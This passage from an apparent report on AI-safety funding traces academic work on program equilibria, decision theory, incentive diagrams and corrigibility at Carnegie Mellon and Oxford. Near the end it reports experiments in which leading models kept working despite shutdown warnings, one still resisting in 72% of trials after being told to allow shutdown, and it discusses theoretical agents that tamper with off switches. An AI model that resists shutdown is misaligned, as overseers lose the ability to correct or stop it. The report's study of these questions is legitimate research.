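Conitzer received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon in 2006, and Duke made him a full professor in 2011. Much of his early work was in computational game theory, the study of how hard it is for a computer to find good strategies. A central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Conitzer and his doctoral adviser, Tuomas Sandholm, showed that no known efficient method can always determine whether even a two-player game has an equilibrium with a high total payoff. In 2017 and 2018, he and Yuan Deng published papers on "disarmament games", in which players take turns giving up some of their options. The players can thereby reach outcomes that a single promise could not secure.

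He had also written about Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle popular with philosophers and agent foundations researchers. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first time. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? "Halfers" say one half, because the coin is fair. "Thirders" say one third, because if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of her awakenings would follow heads. One third of a dollar is also the break-even price of a bet that pays $1 on heads, if Beauty makes the bet every time she wakes.

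In a 2015 paper, Conitzer gave a variant of this puzzle in which evidential decision theory fails. The theory recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. In Conitzer's variant, a follower of the theory would accept a series of bets that guaranteed a loss, whether she was a halfer or a thirder.

Oesterheld came to similar questions through a nonprofit, the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), where he worked before becoming Conitzer's doctoral student at Duke. By 2018 he had designed a program that cooperates by simulating its opponent and had tested it in a tournament. Emery Cooper, who later extended this work at Carnegie Mellon, began her project at the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists grants from Tallinn to that centre of $1,218,000 in 2021 and $1,327,000 in 2023. Philanthropists therefore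 funded both the nonprofit and university sides of this research.

Before the lab opened, Conitzer and Oesterheld had also found a way to take money from anyone who follows causal decision theory. Suppose a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take at most one. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time predicts what she will do, and the seller puts $3 in each box that the forecaster expects her to leave. The buyer reasons that her choice can't change what is in the boxes. The forecaster can have predicted that she would buy at most one box, so she must think at least one box is at least 50% likely to contain the money. That box looks worth at least $1.50 to her, so she buys it. But whichever box she buys contains money only 25% of the time, so it is worth 75 cents on average and she loses an average of 25 cents.

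The lab's stated research directions closely follow these interests. The Future of Life Institute's page *Vincent Conitzer* lists open-source game theory, which covers games between programs, along with commitments between several parties, multi-agent learning, the decision theory behind game theory, and beliefs about one's own place in the world, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Another direction, "Designing preferences, beliefs, and identities for artificial intelligence", is also the title of a 2019 paper by Conitzer.

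### Programs that simulate each other

Oesterheld's program plays the prisoner's dilemma against other programs whose code it can read. With a small probability e, it cooperates. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and copies the result.

When two such programs meet, each may simulate the other, which may simulate the first again, and so on. Each run has a chance e of cooperating without simulating anything, so the chain eventually stops. The innermost program cooperates, the next one copies it, and the cooperation passes back to the real programs. Each real program sets off an average of two nested runs if e is 1/3, and nine if e is 1/10.

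Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A rival replaces its program with one that defects with probability d. The copying program then defects only if it runs a simulation and the simulated rival defects, so it cooperates with probability

c = 1 − (1 − e)d.

The simulated run is independent of the rival's real move, and the rival cannot tell which of the two it is in. Its average payoff is therefore

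(1 − d) × 3c + d × [5c + 1 × (1 − c)] = 3 − (1 − 3e)d − (1 − e)d².

Defecting never helps if e is at most 1/3, because neither of the terms after the 3 can raise the payoff, but a small amount of defection increases the payoff if e is above 1/3.

| Rival's probability of defecting | Rival's payoff if e = 0.1 | If e = 1/3 | If e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.92 | 2.99 | 3.05 |
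| 0.5 | 2.43 | 2.83 | 3.13 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 2.33 | 3.00 |

Occasional defection is more profitable than constant defection. When e is one half, a rival gains by defecting half the time but not by always defecting. The limit also depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a game in which defecting against a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5, which raises the limit to 2/3.

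The simulating program has a practical advantage over FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove its opponent will. It may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, but it is easy to run one. Oesterheld also showed that the two programs cooperate with each other. Because the simulating program copies FairBot's move, it provably cooperates if FairBot does. By Löb's theorem, FairBot can then prove that the simulating program will cooperate, so FairBot cooperates too. Programmers who chose different methods could therefore still cooperate, which they couldn't do with the older program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

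With three players, the simulations can multiply. If each program simulates both others with probability 1 − e, and e is 1/3, the chance that the process ends is at most one half. It may also be unclear whom to punish, since a simulated player may have defected only in response to someone else.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves both problems by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many hypothetical earlier rounds each program simulates. The program simulates every player in those rounds and gives each simulated program a shorter part of the sequence, so the number of rounds counts down to zero. The resulting history shows which player defected first. With this method, programs can sustain any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets more than the others could force it down to.

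Without shared random numbers, some of these outcomes can't be achieved, but repeated simulation still helps. Suppose one player has $3 and can either keep it or send it to a second player, in which case it doubles. The second player can then be greedy and keep all $6, or be fair and return $4. If the first player's program sends the money after one fair simulation, the second player can profit by being greedy a quarter of the time. It then receives the money 75% of the time and keeps an average of $3 when it does, for an expected $2.25, compared with $2 for always being fair. If the program requires two fair simulations, it sends the money only about 56% of the time, and the same strategy earns about $1.69. With two simulations, no rate of greed earns more than always being fair.

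Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer also studied games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. They found that this option can help both players if mistrust is the only obstacle to cooperation, but in some games it makes both worse off. In his 2023 talk, Conitzer called cooperation through readable code a "very theoretical and probably very brittle idea", but added that Oesterheld was working on making it robust.

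### Agents that forget

A simulated program that cannot determine whether it is the real one is in a similar position to Sleeping Beauty. Game theorists study such situations as games with imperfect recall, in which a player can forget information.

A standard example is a driver who comes to two identical exits and cannot remember at either one whether he has already passed the other. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Because the exits look the same to him, he must choose one probability p of driving on at both. His average payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p², which is highest when p is 2/3.

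When he reaches an exit, he might reconsider his plan. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so a thirder would say there is a 60% chance that this is the first. Leaving now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 2 on average if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, so its value is also 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. A thirder who reasons causally therefore has no reason to abandon the plan.

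*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld, Conitzer and colleagues, 2023) showed that this connection is general. A player's average payoff in such a game is a polynomial, like 4p − 3p² but usually with many more variables. The best plan is at the polynomial's highest point, which can be extremely hard to find. The choices that satisfy a causal thirder are points where the polynomial doesn't slope upward in any allowed direction, and finding one belongs to an easier class of problems. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends the analysis to several players. Combining Conitzer's two older interests thus turned a dispute about the right way to reason into questions that computer science referees could check.

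### Bargaining and bounded reasoning

Conitzer and Oesterheld developed safe Pareto improvements for people who have AI systems negotiate for them. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe one does so even if the people have no idea how their systems will bargain.

Suppose two companies send programs to negotiate a contract. If both programs demand the better share, the companies end up in a lawsuit that costs each of them 5. Before the talks, the companies agree that their programs will bargain exactly as they would have without the agreement, but that such a clash will lead to arbitration, which costs each company 1. The agreement saves each company 0.4 on average if the programs would have clashed 10% of the time, and costs them nothing if they would never have clashed.

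It is hard to ensure that the programs still bargain as before. If they take more risks because arbitration is cheap, and clash 60% of the time, the expected cost of clashes rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Conitzer and Oesterheld's guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that the programs play two games with the same structure in the same way. People around Oesterheld's former nonprofit had already discussed an informal version of the idea, "surrogate goals", in which an AI system is made to care about a harmless substitute target so that threats are directed at that target instead.

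Oesterheld and Conitzer developed the theory of bounded inductive rationality with MIRI's Abram Demski. It is the lab's closest work to logical uncertainty. The theory describes an agent that faces a long series of decisions and cannot work everything out. The agent considers competing hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts its reward. It must keep testing any hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than the agent itself expects, but may ignore those whose recommendations repeatedly earn less than predicted.

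If the agent is offered bets on distant digits of π, for example, it learns not to rely on a hypothesis that repeatedly overestimates what the bets will pay. The hypotheses are similar to the traders in logical induction, but the agent uses them to make decisions as well as to assign probabilities. The theory also covers games in which such agents learn about one another. Like logical induction, it describes long-run behavior but provides little information about how soon an agent will choose well.

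### What the money added

Most of the lab's topics are older than its founding gifts.

| Topic | Earlier work by the same people | Work after the gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeping Beauty and imperfect recall | Conitzer, 2015 | Complexity results, 2023 and 2024 |
| Programs that simulate opponents | Oesterheld, 2018 and 2019 | Compatibility with FairBot, 2022; three or more players, 2024 |
| Commitments between players | Deng and Conitzer, 2017 and 2018 | Contracts and mediators for language models, 2026 |
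| Safe Pareto improvements | Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021 | Journal version, 2022 |
| Bounded inductive rationality | MIRI's *Logical Induction*, by other researchers, 2016 | Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023 |

This pattern best fits the hypothesis that grants expanded interests professors already had. Conitzer was a full professor with a long publication record, and he and Oesterheld were already working together. The gifts let him hire more researchers. When CAIF announced the gifts, applications for a postdoctoral position were already open, and CAIF encouraged prospective doctoral students to apply. The work on imperfect recall shows how extra researchers can help. Conitzer had the philosophical puzzle and the computational methods years earlier, but the main complexity results came from his work with Tewolde, a doctoral student.

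Bounded inductive rationality is the topic that the gifts most plausibly made tractable, since the work came after them and deals with one of MIRI's core problems. But Demski's involvement and the work's resemblance to logical induction suggest that much of the groundwork was done at MIRI.

The history of program games suggests that philanthropy may have mattered more before FOCAL existed. By 2004, economists and computer scientists had shown, without money from AI safety donors, that programs could cooperate by checking for exact copies of themselves. The more robust methods that Oesterheld compares came from people with links to MIRI, CHAI or the Foundational Research Institute. Donors may therefore have helped make the topic tractable, but mostly by paying for work outside universities. By the time Conitzer's lab received its gifts, the topic already had definitions, theorems and a list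 of open problems.

The lab has recently begun experimenting on language models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games where selfish play leads to a bad result for everyone. The models consistently defected when they played once with nothing added to encourage cooperation. The researchers then added four arrangements that game theorists expect to support cooperation: playing repeatedly with the same partner, seeing new partners' past behaviour, delegating the choice to a mediator, and signing contracts.

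In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A contract that makes a lone defector pay the other player 2 leaves the defector with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. A mediator can have a similar effect if it cooperates for both players when both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone.

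Contracts and mediators worked best. Reputation worked much less well than repeated play with the same partner, partly because the models did not reward newcomers for having cooperated with others. When the researchers simulated a population in which successful models became more common, 90% to 100% of outcomes were cooperative. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation can also be harmful, for instance when agents collude against everyone else. They left for future work games between programs that read each other's code.

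*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* applies the lab's older theory in these experiments and finds that signs of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. The question of whether similar agents should cooperate goes back to MIRI's example of an agent playing against its own copy, but by 2026 researchers could test it on real systems. The spread of language models contributed at least as much to that change as the lab's donors did.

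Bryan Wilder, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who does not list an affiliation with FOCAL, has also studied why AI agents cooperate, working with Andrew Perrault of Ohio State University. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation supported the work. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that an agent may help its copy because it cares about the group, or only because the copy shares its goals. Giving the agents conflicting interests would distinguish the two, since an agent that helps only because of shared goals should then stop.

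In one of Perrault and Wilder's simulations, a language model has 9 credits and another has 20. The first model chooses which tasks the two will do, which determines how much each earns. At the end of the round, each must pay 10 credits for upkeep, and a model whose balance falls below zero shuts down permanently. Perrault and Wilder found that models from different developers cooperate for substantively different reasons. Their paper cites Conitzer and Oesterheld and discusses how causal, evidential and functional decision theory differ over cooperation with copies. It is better evidence of academic demand than another FOCAL paper would be, because the government funded it. But recent incidents in which OpenAI's models cooperated during training also prompted the work, so it is hard to tell how much FOCAL influenced it.

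### The Laboratory for Social Minds

Tallinn gave another Carnegie Mellon group, the Laboratory for Social Minds, $11,000 in 2021 and $244,000 in 2022. SFF organised both grants and lists them as general support. The laboratory's director, Simon DeDeo, studies how people and societies think and argue, often by analysing large historical records. In one project, he and his colleagues measured how new ideas spread through speeches in the French Revolution's parliament. He has also studied what makes people find an explanation satisfying.

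The laboratory's work on explanation touches on how an agent should reason, but most of its research describes what people do, so most of it is not adjacent research. Counting every grant from an AI safety donor to Carnegie Mellon as support for agent foundations would overstate the total by about $250,000.

### The conferences on campus

The agent foundations conferences at Carnegie Mellon ran from 3 to 7 March 2025 and from 2 to 6 March 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund reportedly contributed about $20,700 to the 2025 meeting, or roughly $590 for each of about 35 people. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* offered free admission and meals, but attendees had to pay for their own travel and accommodation. The organisers also invited papers, which did not have to be exclusive to the conference.

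Iliad, an outside organisation that runs events on the mathematics of AI alignment, organised the 2026 meeting, the third in the series. Iliad later received $20,000 from Tallinn through SFF, with a further $159,000 available if it raised matching funds. The grant was for Iliad's general work, not for Carnegie Mellon.

Neither conference announcement named a member of the university's faculty as an organiser or speaker. Conitzer and Oesterheld's presence may have made the campus a natural choice. The programme overlapped with their work on decision theory and games, but they had been working on those subjects for years before the first conference. For the faculty to adopt the field, professors would have to supervise theses, teach courses or publish papers on topics new to them, such as logical counterfactuals or the trustworthiness of an agent's successors. A week of talks by visitors can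 introduce people to such problems, but it doesn't give professors the time or students to work on them.

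## What did grants support at Oxford?

Philosophers, computer scientists and policy researchers at Oxford worked on topics related to agent foundations in separate groups with different funders. Two institutes that have since closed, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), received most of the money.

| Group | Grants | What the money was for | Closest work to agent foundations |
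|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, 2005–2024 | About $20.4 million from Open Philanthropy, in eight grants | Mainly training, biosecurity, AI governance and general support | Interruptible agents; inferring preferences |
| GPI, 2018–2025 | About $17.6 million from Open Philanthropy, in six grants | Research fellows and running costs | Shutdown, expected utility and decision theory |
| Jakob Foerster's lab | £166,370 from CAIF, 2021–2023 | One postdoctoral researcher | Agents that influence each other's learning |
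| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $311,000 from Tallinn through SFF, 2025 | General support | None, because it works on policy |

The last group's funding shows why a university's grant total is a poor measure of support for theory. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also recommended $719,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab, bringing its recommendations for Oxford policy work in that round to more than $1 million. SFF's published list for the round includes no theory group at the university.

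### What the Future of Humanity Institute's money was for

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) to study the largest questions about humanity's future. Its first money came from James Martin, who also funded the Oxford research school now named after him. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, reports that Martin's school supplied 60% of FHI's funding up to 2016, while the insurer Amlin and private donors supplied 20% each.

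In its early years, FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They sometimes wrote about less relevant subjects to bring in money, and Amlin funded research on risks in the insurance industry. Funding rose after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. FHI's researchers won $1.8 million in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round, and the European Research Council gave €2 million for work on decisions under deep uncertainty.

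Open Philanthropy made its first large grant to FHI, of £1,620,452, in March 2017. FHI planned to put £1 million of it into reserves, so that it could offer people jobs before it knew whether other grants would arrive. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) gives Bostrom's originality as a strategist as the main reason for the grant, and also mentions FHI's technical collaboration with Google DeepMind. Open Philanthropy worried that junior researchers at FHI got little guidance from senior ones. Its advisors had made a similar complaint about MIRI the year before.

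A much larger award followed in July 2018, worth up to £13,428,434 over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, the largest parts were for a training programme, biosecurity research and AI governance. Later grants paid for doctoral students and more places on the training programme. Nothing from MIRI's agenda is among the stated purposes of the two largest grants, although a young researcher paid from general funds could have chosen such a topic.

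Smaller donors sometimes funded work closer to theory. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $28,320 to an engineer, James Bernardi, to work for eight months with Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at FHI. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues describe the project in *July 2021* as a practical demonstration of Cohen's research. Cohen had published with Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, on how an agent might be capable without seeking power over the wider world. The fund left the choice of engineer largely to Cohen.

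### Stuart Armstrong on interruption and preferences

FHI hired the mathematician Stuart Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011. He had already written an FHI report on "utility indifference", a way to stop an agent from resisting shutdown. For example, if an agent expects a utility of 10 from running and 3 from being switched off, its designers add a bonus of 7 for being switched off. Both outcomes are then worth 10, so the agent gains nothing by resisting shutdown, but it also gains nothing by keeping the switch working. Armstrong and three MIRI researchers discussed this weakness in the 2015 paper that set out MIRI's requirements for a correctable agent.

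In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind studied how a robot might learn to avoid interruption. In their example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or go outside to fetch more. It rains half the time, and then someone has to carry the robot back in. Suppose the owner values sorting at 6, fetching at 10, and a trip that ends in the rain at 0. A robot that averages the results of going outside gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is less than the 6 it gets from sorting, so it learns to stay indoors.

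A common learning method called Q-learning avoids this mistake because it values a move by the best step the robot could take next, even if the robot takes a different one. If the robot treats a person's intervention as a step it was made to take, going outside keeps its value of 10. A similar method, Sarsa, uses the step that actually followed and would settle on 5, but Orseau and Armstrong showed how to correct it. They proved a comparable result for an idealised agent that, like AIXI, considers every computable environment. Their guarantee concerns what an agent learns from being interrupted, and is less reassuring about an agent that understands the switch in advance and plans to disable it.

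Armstrong's other main subject was how to infer what people want. Someone who always takes tea instead of coffee may like tea and choose well, like coffee and always choose badly, or have no preference and act from habit. All three explanations fit everything she will ever do. Scientists usually choose the simplest explanation that fits, but in 2018 Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that this doesn't help here, because the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. A machine therefore needs some prior assumption about how people make mistakes. That is a problem for CHAI's assistance games, in which a robot that misreads its owner can become confident enough to overrule her.

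Open Philanthropy could not have been the source of these interests, because Armstrong's first report on indifference came seven years before its large grants and the interruption paper came a year before them. Martin's money is a more likely source. Sandberg describes FHI as a greenhouse, where researchers could show that progress on an odd topic was possible before handing it to others. He is describing his own institute, but Armstrong's work fits the description, since it turned a worry about off switches into definitions and proofs when few academics were interested.

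### The causal study of incentives

Another line of research studies what an AI system has reason to influence, given how its designers score it. It began at DeepMind, the only institution listed on Everitt, Ortega and colleagues' *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), which gave rules for reading an agent's incentives off a diagram. Ryan Carey of Oxford then worked with members of the same team on *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), which argued that earlier work had overstated some of these incentives. *Agent Incentives* (2021) merged the two papers. Four of its five authors listed DeepMind as an affiliation, and Carey was the only one from Oxford.

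In a causal influence diagram, arrows connect three kinds of variable: the agent's decision, the score it tries to raise, and everything else. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent sees the variable's value before it chooses.

Take a system that recommends posts. It sees a model of the user's original opinions and chooses posts. The posts affect her later opinions, and both the posts and her later opinions affect how often she clicks. The system's score is the number of clicks, so one route through the diagram is

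posts → later opinions → clicks.

*Agent Incentives* proves that an agent can have an incentive to control a variable exactly when a route like this runs from its decision, through the variable, to its score. The user's later opinions are on such a route. Her original opinions also affect clicks, but the system can't change them, so it has no incentive to try.

To illustrate the incentive's effect with invented numbers, suppose a user with moderate opinions clicks on 3 in 10 calm posts and 2 in 10 provocative ones. A long run of provocative posts makes her opinions more extreme, and she then clicks on 6 in 10 provocative posts.

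| Posts recommended | Actual clicks per 10 posts | Clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 3 | 3 |
| Provocative | 6 | 2 |

A system scored on actual clicks recommends provocative posts to a user. If she saw the same posts but kept the opinions she would have had after calm ones, clicks would fall from 6 to 2, so 4 of the 6 clicks come from the change in her opinions.

The designers could instead score the system on the clicks that a separate model predicts from her original opinions. No arrow leads from her later opinions to the score, so the system no longer has an incentive to change them. It recommends calm posts because 3 is more than 2. It still has a reason to find posts she likes, and her opinions may still change as a side effect of what she reads.

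The remedy works only if the model predicts what the original user would do. *Agent Incentives* suggests training it on how people respond to each post when it is shown on its own. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that designers commonly train such models on past user data instead. That data already reflects how recommendations change people, so it can reintroduce the incentive even though the diagram seems to exclude it. Designers can therefore rely on a diagram only to the extent that they know which variables affect which others.

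*Agent Incentives* also applies this method to fairness. In its example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school they attended, and the school affects their grades, so the best predictor responds to race even though race is not one of its inputs. Gender has no effect on grades in this example, so the best predictor doesn't need to use it. Removing the school from the predictor's inputs removes the incentive to respond to race.

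*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a general survey of the field, discusses the diagrams. It presents the recommender example alongside a simulation by Evans and colleagues, in which a Q-learning system learned to polarise users early because this made its later recommendations succeed more often.

Grants from AI safety donors explain little of this work. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges funding from the Leverhulme Trust and Canada's national science agency, and DeepMind employed most of its authors. Influence diagrams were already decades old, and Judea Pearl's theory of causation gave researchers accepted definitions and proof methods, so the topic was tractable for anyone interested in it. DeepMind had people with the time and interest to work on it.

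### Learning among several agents

Jakob Foerster's lab at Oxford studies agents that learn while other agents are learning. CAIF supported it in 2021, when it was new. Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon, another CAIF grantee, also held a post at Oxford.

Learning is harder when other agents are learning too. Consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and gives a lone defector 5. An agent that treats its partner's behaviour as fixed sees that defecting always scores higher, and two such agents end up with 1 point each a round. An agent that expects its partner to learn can do better by cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Over 100 rounds, a partner who always defects then gets 5 + 99 × 1 = 104 points, while one who always cooperates gets 300, so the partner learns to cooperate.

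Foerster and his colleagues had built agents that take their partner's learning into account by 2017, four years before the grant. Two of these agents often learned to copy each other and cooperate, whereas ordinary learners learned to defect. This research is adjacent to MIRI's because both concern agents that must reason about each other, but it uses trained neural networks and simulations, while MIRI used proofs.

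The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) first announced $200,000 for Christian Schroeder de Witt to join the lab, and later recorded the sum as £166,370. Schroeder de Witt worked on learning in groups of agents and on how people and AI systems interact. CAIF credits the grant with adding the lab's first postdoctoral researcher and helping the lab grow faster. The claim of faster growth is modest and fits the dates. The grant expanded an interest that Foerster already had. CAIF's list of grants to the end of 2024 shows no renewal for the lab.

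### Philosophers on shutdown and expected utility

GPI's mission was to study how to do the most good, and most of its research was on ethics and economics. Its first grant from Open Philanthropy, in February 2018, was £2,410,953 over five years for general support. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2020)* describes the next grant as funding to hire early-career fellows in philosophy or economics. Neither grant's stated purpose mentions AI, but fellows largely chose their own subjects, and some chose questions on MIRI's list.

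Decision theory was one of the subjects that grants supported at Oxford. In "The Evidentialist's Wager" (2021), William MacAskill of GPI and four colleagues, including Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, considered an altruist who can't decide between causal and evidential decision theory. Suppose she can give up 1 unit of value to help strangers by 2, and 1,000 distant people who reason as she does face the same choice. The direct gain of 1 counts under both theories. Under evidential theory, her giving is also evidence that the other 1,000 will give, which adds a further gain of 1,000. If she had to give up 3 units instead of 1, she should refuse under causal theory, and under evidential theory she should accept only if the others' choices still did good overall. The case for following evidential theory is strongest when the others help people she cares about and give up little themselves,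 because even a small credence in evidential theory can then outweigh a larger credence in causal theory.

The conflict is clearer in a case where the altruist can take two boxes of medicine or only the closed one. The open box holds enough for one patient. The closed box holds enough for ten, but only if a forecaster who is almost never wrong predicted that she would leave the open one behind. Under causal theory, she should take both boxes and save one extra life. Under evidential theory, she should take only the closed box, for an advantage of about nine lives. If she gives evidential theory a 5% chance of being right, taking both looks better, since 0.95 × 1 is more than 0.05 × 9. But if 1,000 people who reason as she does face the same choice elsewhere, her choice is also evidence about theirs under evidential theory. Taking only the closed box then looks better, since 0.05 × 9,000 =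 450, which is more than 0.95.

GPI's economists also worked on topics close to those of Conitzer's lab. A 2024 working paper by Eric Chen, Alexis Ghersengorin and Sami Petersen is about imperfect recall and delegating tasks to AI.

Elliott Thornley did GPI's best-known work on shutdown. He considered an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it. Suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and being shut down at 2. The chance of a press is 50% if it does nothing, 10% if it tries to prevent one, and 90% if it tries to cause one. Doing nothing is worth 6, trying to prevent a press is worth 9.2, and trying to cause one is worth 2.8, so the agent tries to prevent it. If the agent preferred being shut down, it would try to cause a press. Thornley proved that agents behave this way under six assumptions, most of them standard in decision theory.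 A less familiar one is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

Thornley proposes building an agent with no preference between being shut down early and being shut down late. Having no preference differs from being indifferent. An agent that is indifferent between two outcomes will prefer either one if a dollar is added to it, while an agent with no preference may still have none after the dollar is added. Slightly improving the outcome of staying on therefore gives the agent no reason to protect itself from shutdown. However long it runs, it still prefers doing its work well to doing it badly. In 2025 Thornley and four colleagues tested the idea by training simple agents with a reward that shrinks when they keep choosing the same shutdown time.

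An agent that can't rank every pair of outcomes can avoid a money pump by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up. Without that rule, it might swap "early shutdown plus a dollar" for late shutdown, and then swap late shutdown for early shutdown without the dollar. Adam Bales, also at GPI, argued in 2023 that the need to avoid exploitation does not show that advanced AI will act as though it maximises expected utility. His argument and Thornley's criticism of coherence theorems matter to the shutdown proposal because they defend the kind of agent it needs.

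General support from Open Philanthropy paid for much of the research environment where Thornley and Bales worked, but Thornley's fellowship from the Center for AI Safety is better evidence of a funder's influence because it supported him specifically for this work. He had also published on population ethics and did not need AI safety money to have a career in philosophy, so the fellowship may well have affected which subject he spent his time on.

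### What happened after the institutes closed

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024. The institute says on its website that the Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and recalls that after the funder and the university had approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. Both accounts come from FHI's side. The university's statement, quoted in the forum discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, gave no reason.

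FHI did not close for lack of money, and more funding alone would not have produced more theory research there. Sandberg says that a large part of the 2018 award went unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to handle hiring and then froze hiring altogether. The freeze can't have blocked every grant, because Open Philanthropy awarded another $3,121,861 for FHI's early-career programmes in 2021. Open Philanthropy also sent $400,000 for FHI's administration through a charity, Effective Ventures, instead of the university.

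The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025. It announced the date on its website but gave no reason. Open Philanthropy's last listed grants to GPI, in October 2023, were for operating costs, and its 2021 grant was due to last four years, until about the time of the closure. The timing is consistent with GPI running out of money, but GPI had other funders, and the dates would also fit a planned end, a university decision or staff departures. FHI's troubles with its faculty are not evidence of why GPI closed.

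Some of FHI's work had left Oxford before either closure. Armstrong had left to co-found a company, Aligned AI. The AI governance team became an independent nonprofit in 2021, which Sandberg attributes to the faculty's restrictions. Tallinn went on to fund that nonprofit. In 2025 SFF recommended $756,000 for it, most of it as a matching pledge, and $60,000 for the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, Bostrom's new organisation. Researchers at DeepMind worked on the causal study of incentives throughout, so FHI's closure is a poor test of whether that work depended on grants.

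Research on shutdown is a better test because it continued after GPI closed. Thornley moved to MIT. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes that an AI system should compare options first by whether they obey a shutdown command and only then by how well they do the task, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh disobedience.

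David Thorstad, a former GPI researcher, criticised the whole line of argument in June 2026. He compares a well-trained AI system to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. What the dog wants most in general doesn't determine what it does after a command. He also argues that the technical solutions impose a high "safety tax", meaning they make AI systems worse at their work.

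Thorstad is equally sceptical of experiments in which AI systems resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models kept working in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% or less in two, but only to 72% in the third, Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply removed the resistance. Thorstad concludes that people should give shutdown commands clearly and that the experiments are weak evidence about catastrophes.

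Of the Oxford topics, shutdown best fits the hypothesis that grants made a problem tractable. Armstrong and MIRI's researchers supplied early definitions while few academics were interested, philosophers on philanthropic fellowships added theorems, and others then joined the debate. But many of them were not independent of the original donors. Thorstad had worked at GPI, and SFF recommended $1,133,000 for Schlatter's employer, Palisade Research, in 2025. Companies also gave researchers a separate reason to study the problem by releasing AI systems on which anyone could test it.

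## Can grant money move academics to new questions?

The professors who received grants at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford mostly used them to extend their existing work. Studies of other sciences suggest that this is normal. Money can get a scientist to work on a new question, but even a small change of topic is expensive. The funders who wrote calls for proposals in this area also mostly asked researchers to move away from agent foundations.

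### What a small change of direction costs

The most direct estimate comes from American biomedicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examined how scientists respond when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, calls for proposals on a particular topic. It compared 453 calls from 2006 to 2009, typically worth $2 million to $3 million each, with the publication records of scientists who applied to NIH. The comparison indicates roughly how far applicants would move from their previous work.

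The analysis had to allow for competition, because a larger award also attracts more applicants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a call offers $1 million and ten equally good specialists apply. A newcomer to the topic would have a one in eleven chance of winning, for an expected gain of about $91,000. She would not apply, because learning the subject and writing the proposal would take $150,000 worth of her time. If the funder doubled the award and ten more specialists applied, her expected gain would rise only to about $95,000. The award would have to exceed $3.15 million for her to gain by competing against those twenty specialists.

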